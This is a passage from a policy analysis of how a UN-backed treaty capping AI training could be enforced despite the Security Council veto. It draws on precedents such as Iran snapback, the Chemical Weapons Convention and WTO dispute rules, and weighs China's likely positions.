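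A second possibility is that the United States and China make a deal first and the UN endorses it later. The Center on International Cooperation describes the UN's processes as a place where the US-China deal and the efforts of smaller coalitions "might eventually meet". The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty developed roughly this way. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and the General Assembly commended the finished treaty the following year.

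Climate policy offers a more recent precedent. Xi and President Barack Obama announced their countries' climate targets together in November 2014, and almost every state adopted the Paris Agreement thirteen months later. But under that agreement each country sets its own target, and reviews of progress are to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". Those terms suited China, which had long resisted outside checks on its emissions. An AI agreement reached in the same way might have nearly universal membership but give the Council nothing to enforce.

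So far, little suggests that either government plans to take its AI understandings to the UN. No such proposal appears in the joint outcomes of September or the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting. Wang mentioned the Security Council in his September briefing, but in connection with the post-war order and the danger of militarism.

In September the two leaders agreed that Iran should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, but China kept defending its recent veto of the Iran expert panel. China's agreement with Washington on an aim therefore does not guarantee its vote for monitoring or penalties.

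For now, the first interpretation better fits what the two governments have done, though an incident channel and some disputed remarks are limited evidence. A joint US-Chinese draft resolution on AI would be the clearest evidence for the second.

### The United States refuses inspection too

China's defenders can reply that nobody has made China a fair offer. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). If inspectors could enter Chinese data centres but not American ones, China would have good reason to refuse, and its refusal would not show whether it would accept a reciprocal arrangement.

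The American record on inspection gives this reply some force. When the United States put the Chemical Weapons Convention into domestic law in 1998, Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It has also defied the International Court of Justice, which ruled against it in 1986 over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

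Still, nobody has tested China's willingness, so it can't be assumed. American opposition lets China support verification without having to accept inspections. For instance, China has called for new talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, knowing that the United States has long opposed them. If the United States came to support verification for AI, China would have to decide whether to act on what its scientists have been saying.

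Governments sometimes change their minds about inspectors. For decades the Soviet Union treated on-site inspection as a cover for spying. But under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it let American inspectors work permanently outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Soviet leadership had changed and wanted the treaty, and each side got the same access.

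The United States could test China's position on AI with a small offer of the same kind, inviting Chinese experts to count the chips in one American data centre in return for a similar visit in China. A refusal would make it much harder to argue that China was only waiting for fair terms. If China accepted, it would be agreeing to the sort of routine visit it already allows at its chemical plants, which is easier to accept than a short-notice search of an undeclared laboratory.

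## Could a referral clause get round the veto, and would China accept it?

A referral clause cannot get round the veto by itself. It brings a violation to the Council with an official finding, but China can still veto any penalty. Governments have devised several ways to limit or sidestep a veto, and an AI treaty could borrow any of them. If the violator were a Chinese company, only snapback or penalties imposed by the treaty's own agency would be likely to change the outcome, and China would have to agree to either one beforehand.

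### How snapback reverses the veto

Snapback comes from resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015. The resolution endorsed a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Any participant that believed another was seriously breaking the deal could notify the Council, which then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically.

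Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto". A permanent member can normally veto the imposition of sanctions, but under resolution 2231, once a participant had given notice, it could veto keeping them lifted, so China could not prevent their return. The Council's promises to punish further violations by Syria and North Korea were weaker because acting on them required another vote, and China used its veto.

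The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but nearly every other Council member held that it had lost the right. The attempt in 2025 went further:

- On 28 August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran.
- On 19 September, the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, which South Korea had put forward as Council president. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.
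- On 26 September, China and Russia proposed a six-month extension of resolution 2231. It failed by the same numbers.
- On 27 September, the 30 days ran out. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions in force from that date.
- On 18 October, the day resolution 2231 was originally due to expire, China, Iran and Russia declared that all its provisions had ended.

Both drafts fell well short of nine votes, so the Western members did not need their vetoes.

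### China's refusal to recognise the sanctions

China and its partners had two main legal objections. Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) argued in *Letter dated 18 October 2025* that the three European governments had stopped meeting their own commitments and had not exhausted the deal's procedure for settling disputes. Under that procedure, a complaint could spend up to 50 days with a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board before going to the Council. The United Kingdom replied that resolution 2231 required only a notification.

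China's argument had some merit. Sedehi points out that the Europeans started the dispute procedure in 2020 but never completed it, and that they had once used the same argument against Iran. But the International Court of Justice has been wary of the idea that a party loses its rights under an agreement by breaking it, and most Council members sided with the Europeans.

China lost the argument over whether the sanctions had returned, but it could still obstruct their enforcement. The Council's Iran sanctions committee works by consensus, so any member can block a decision by objecting within ten days. By June 2026 the revived committee had not met, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). China and Russia had apparently stopped it from updating the sanctions list, appointing eight proposed experts and sending the Council a report. The committee did let through 13 requests for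 exemptions from the asset freeze. Each time, China and Russia wrote that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

The Iran expert panel had no members when China and Russia vetoed its renewal in September 2026. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council had failed for a year to agree on whom to appoint.

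The quarrel also affected unrelated work. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) links it to a long delay in the Council's subsidiary bodies. Members could not agree on who should lead the Iran committee, so each month's Council president acted as caretaker. Russia blamed the Europeans for refusing to agree on chairs for the other bodies unless the Iran committee was included.

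The dispute even weakened a referral by the IAEA's board, which reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026. China maintained that the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue in October 2025. China, Iran and Russia had also told the IAEA's head in a letter that the agency's duty to report under resolution 2231 had lapsed, according to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London.

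### Snapback in an AI treaty

An AI treaty would have no old sanctions to restore, so the Council would first have to adopt penalties under Chapter VII and suspend them. The treaty's members could not do this for it, and China could veto the resolution. The Council would also have to find in advance that breaking the training cap would threaten the peace. It made a similarly general finding about the spread of weapons in resolution 1540, with China's support.

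If China let the resolution pass and the agency later confirmed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had broken the cap, the penalties would take effect after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. The United States could veto that decision. China might then refuse to recognise the penalties and stop the committee from working, as it did over Iran.

That refusal might do less damage than in Iran's case. Sanctions on Iran work badly without China, Iran's main oil customer. An order to stop supplying advanced chips to a Chinese laboratory would depend mostly on manufacturers outside China and their governments. Many of them would probably obey, though the order would matter less as China made more of its own chips.

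The drafters could close some of the gaps China used over Iran. The agency's finding could trigger the penalties, so nobody would have to argue about whether a rival government was entitled to complain. The resolution could state that no other dispute procedure had to come first. The sanctions committee could decide by majority. The agency's own inspectors could monitor compliance, which would avoid an annual vote to renew a monitoring panel.

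China has not rejected snapback in principle. It voted for resolution 2231, and on the day an attempt to extend the resolution failed, it called it "the victory of multilateralism", according to the United Nations. China's complaint was about who had invoked snapback and how. But snapback would be useless if it required consensus, and in June 2026 China's delegate objected that the Council had "never reached a consensus" on the Europeans' right to invoke it, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), an automatic transcript.

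China would also worry about how the penalties would end. Lifting them would normally take a new resolution, so the United States could keep a Chinese company under UN sanctions indefinitely by vetoing one. A rule ending the penalties once inspectors certified compliance would remove that danger. But China accepted snapback when the target was Iran and the deal brought Iran immediate relief, and it has much less reason to accept it for its own companies, especially after losing the 2025 dispute.

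### Penalties without the Council

The treaty's members could instead agree on penalties among themselves, which is legal because each state consents to the penalties when it joins. The agency could suspend a violator's voting rights or access to shared computing power. It could also require every member to stop selling chips and cloud services to the developer. These penalties would not need a Council vote, but they would not bind countries outside the treaty.

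The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, though not an encouraging one. In April 2021 its members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the treaty's organisation, after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. China voted against the suspension but could not block it. The penalty did Syria little harm, and a ban on chip sales would hurt an AI developer far more than losing a vote in such an organisation.

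China has accepted heavier penalties in trade. Under World Trade Organization rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The same applies to the winner's right to retaliate with tariffs if the loser does not comply. China accepted these rules because membership gave it secure access to foreign markets. This is the best evidence that China might agree to automatic penalties, but an AI treaty would have to offer something comparably valuable, such as dependable access to advanced chips.

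The trade system also has a weakness similar to the Iran committee's. The United States began blocking the appointment of appeal judges in 2017, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear cases. A government that loses a case can therefore leave it unresolved by appealing. An AI agency would need an appointment process that no single member could block.

Outside pressure can work without a penalty. In 2019 scientists traced much of an unexplained rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys the ozone layer, to two provinces in eastern China. China stepped up its inspections and emissions fell, though the members of the ozone treaty never punished it. But scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure the gas in the air, and nobody can detect an AI training run that way.

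A member can usually leave a treaty after giving notice, and China might do so if the penalties were severe enough. It would then lose the benefits it had joined for. The other members could keep the sales ban if the treaty allowed it, although China would call this a unilateral sanction.

### A duty to abstain

A treaty could require a state to abstain in the Council whenever the agency had found a violation on its territory. The Charter's own duty to abstain does not cover Chapter VII, so this would be a new obligation. But a treaty cannot amend the Charter, so if China voted no anyway, its vote would probably still count and the draft resolution would fail. China would then have broken two treaty obligations, which might embarrass it but would not cut off the developer's supply of chips.

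The campaign to revive the Charter's duty to abstain would not help either. Liechtenstein's draft resolution identifies two situations in which a state is a party to a dispute: an unlawful threat or use of force, and a competing territorial claim. Liechtenstein's ambassador described them at a meeting on Council reform in April 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly*. A dispute over a company that trained too large a model would fit neither. No permanent member is sponsoring the draft.

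A duty to abstain would be more useful inside the agency, where the treaty itself sets the voting rules. China has already accepted such a rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars both the state requesting a challenge inspection and the state facing it from taking part in the executive body's decision on whether to stop it. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to findings of violation and to penalties.

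### Promises to use the veto less

Permanent members could also promise not to veto certain resolutions. Two existing initiatives ask for such a promise in cases of mass atrocity. Since 2015, France and Mexico have promoted a proposal for the five permanent members to collectively suspend the veto in cases of genocide, crimes against humanity and large-scale war crimes. France said at the April meeting that 107 states supported it. A separate code of conduct asks all Council members not to vote against credible drafts that aim to prevent or end such crimes. France and the United Kingdom have signed the code, but China, Russia and the United States have not.

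These are political promises, so a veto that breaks one is still valid. They would also cover very few AI cases. An attack on civilians with an AI-designed pathogen might qualify as a crime against humanity, but a breach of a training cap would not. The Caribbean states want to go further by limiting the veto whenever the Council deals with a threat to the peace under Chapter VII. That would cover AI, but it would remove the veto from the decisions for which the great powers demanded it in 1945.

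The permanent members might more easily agree to a narrower promise not to veto measures against terrorists, or against a state that had admitted to a violation. China would give up little by agreeing, so the promise would also make little difference.

### Taking the case to the General Assembly

China supported resolution 76/262, the 2022 rule that makes the Assembly debate every veto. But it warned that the rule was "likely to cause procedural confusion and chaos", according to Liu, a reporter at the South China Morning Post.

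China has since used these debates to defend itself. When the Assembly discussed the Hormuz veto on 16 April 2026, China's delegate said that the vote "stands on the right side of history" and had helped to bring about a ceasefire, according to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026). Kuwait replied for six Arab states that the sponsors had consulted for nearly three weeks and circulated six versions of the draft. The Assembly's president urged governments to propose resolutions of their own. So if China vetoed an AI resolution, it would face criticism in the Assembly, and perhaps an Assembly resolution, but no sanctions.

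The Assembly can also act under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution. When a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to the peace, nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session, and no permanent member can veto the call. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, including sanctions, but no state has to carry them out.

In May 1951, during the Korean War, the Assembly recommended that states stop shipping arms, oil and other strategic goods to mainland China, whose Communist government did not yet hold China's seat. Western countries largely complied, while the Soviet bloc kept trading. An Assembly call to stop selling chips to a Chinese developer might divide states in a similar way. It would also need a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions, and China has spent years winning support among developing countries.

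China's attitude to emergency sessions of the General Assembly depends on the subject. It abstained when the Security Council called one on Ukraine in February 2022. At another session, in December 2023, it voted for a ceasefire in Gaza after the United States had vetoed a draft Council resolution calling for one. China would therefore find it awkward to argue that the Assembly has no right to take up a matter after a veto.

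China attacks American chip controls as unilateral, but it could not easily say the same of an embargo recommended by two-thirds of the states voting in the General Assembly. Such a recommendation would also make it politically easier for governments already willing to cut off a developer to do so.

### China's position on changing the veto

China defends the veto but says states should use it sparingly. In a Council debate in November 2025, Fu called it "a necessary arrangement" that prevents confrontation among major countries, and a "safety valve". He also complained that "some country" had repeatedly abused its veto over Gaza, clearly meaning the United States. He asked that country to show restraint but proposed no rule requiring it, or China, to do so.

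Fu explained China's approach to Council reform a few days later. He wanted more seats for developing countries, with special attention to Africa, and insisted on "a package solution" covering all the main issues, including the veto. He opposed deadlines, piecemeal changes and any rush to negotiate a text. He also called the existing talks among governments the "main channel" for reform, a phrase China also uses for the UN's role in AI. The talks began in 2009, and governments still haven't agreed on a text to negotiate.

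A package solution would make a special rule for AI very unlikely. A limit on the veto in AI cases is the kind of separate step China opposes, and a formal limit would also need a Charter amendment.

Some of China's friends disagree with it about the veto. Pakistan told the April meeting that states should abolish the veto or severely restrict it, and the African states supported measures to encourage restraint. China has accepted some general language on the subject. UN members adopted the Pact for the Future by consensus in September 2024 and promised in it to discuss limiting the veto's "scope and use", as Japan's ambassador recalled in 山﨑 (2025), *安保理改革に関する政府間交渉(IGN)における山﨑大使ステートメント*. But China has not accepted real limits, and neither have the United States and Russia.

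### Two violations, six options

The table applies each option to two violations of the training cap, one by a company in China and one by a criminal group using stolen chips.

| Option | Company in China | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Snapback | Could impose penalties over China's objection, if China had accepted it beforehand | Might save time, but a veto is unlikely anyway |
| Agency penalties | Could cut off supplies, if the main chip suppliers belonged to the treaty | Members could act under their own laws |
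| Duty to abstain | Would work only if China kept its promise | No change |
| Voluntary restraint | Would work only if China kept its promise | Might help if a permanent member's friend sheltered the group |
| Debate under resolution 76/262 | No change beyond embarrassment | No change |
| Uniting for Peace | Could widen a voluntary embargo | Could support voluntary action if the Council was deadlocked |

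Agency penalties look more promising than snapback for dealing with the Chinese company, because they do not need a Council resolution and China has accepted something similar in trade. The agency could cut the company off from most of the world's advanced chips if the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined the treaty and some arrangement covered Taiwan's chipmakers, but it could do little if they stayed out.

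None of the six options would make much difference in dealing with the criminal group, because the Council could probably act against it already. The more likely obstacle is a sanctions committee that decides by consensus, like the one in which China delayed the listing of Masood Azhar. Letting the committee add names by majority vote would help more here than any limit on the veto, and the Council could make that change without amending the Charter.

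### A strict clause that nobody joins

A clause strong enough to bind China would have to bind the United States too, and both might refuse to join. The current American administration rejects international control of AI, and a future one would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. China has said nothing to suggest it would let foreigners punish its leading companies. If the two countries stayed out, most of the world's advanced AI developers would be outside the treaty.

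Supporters of a weaker clause can reply that it would be worth having even if it reached only non-state groups and countries without a veto. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked in roughly this way for more than fifty years. China has voted for sanctions on third countries and for binding rules against terrorists, so it might well accept such a clause. The clause would also become more useful as dangerous models became cheaper to train and more countries could train them.

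But this would leave out the companies most likely to train the largest models. It would also clash with China's demand for equal rights to develop AI, and some developing countries would refuse to sign.

A better compromise would be a referral clause that applied to every member on the same terms. The agency would report a violation in Shenzhen or San Francisco the same way as one in a small state. China and the United States could still veto sanctions on themselves, but that privilege would come from the Charter, and the treaty would not add another. A violation by a company in either country would still lead to an official finding against the company, and the other country could respond by suspending its own compliance. China could accept this without giving up its veto, but it would have to let inspectors make the finding.
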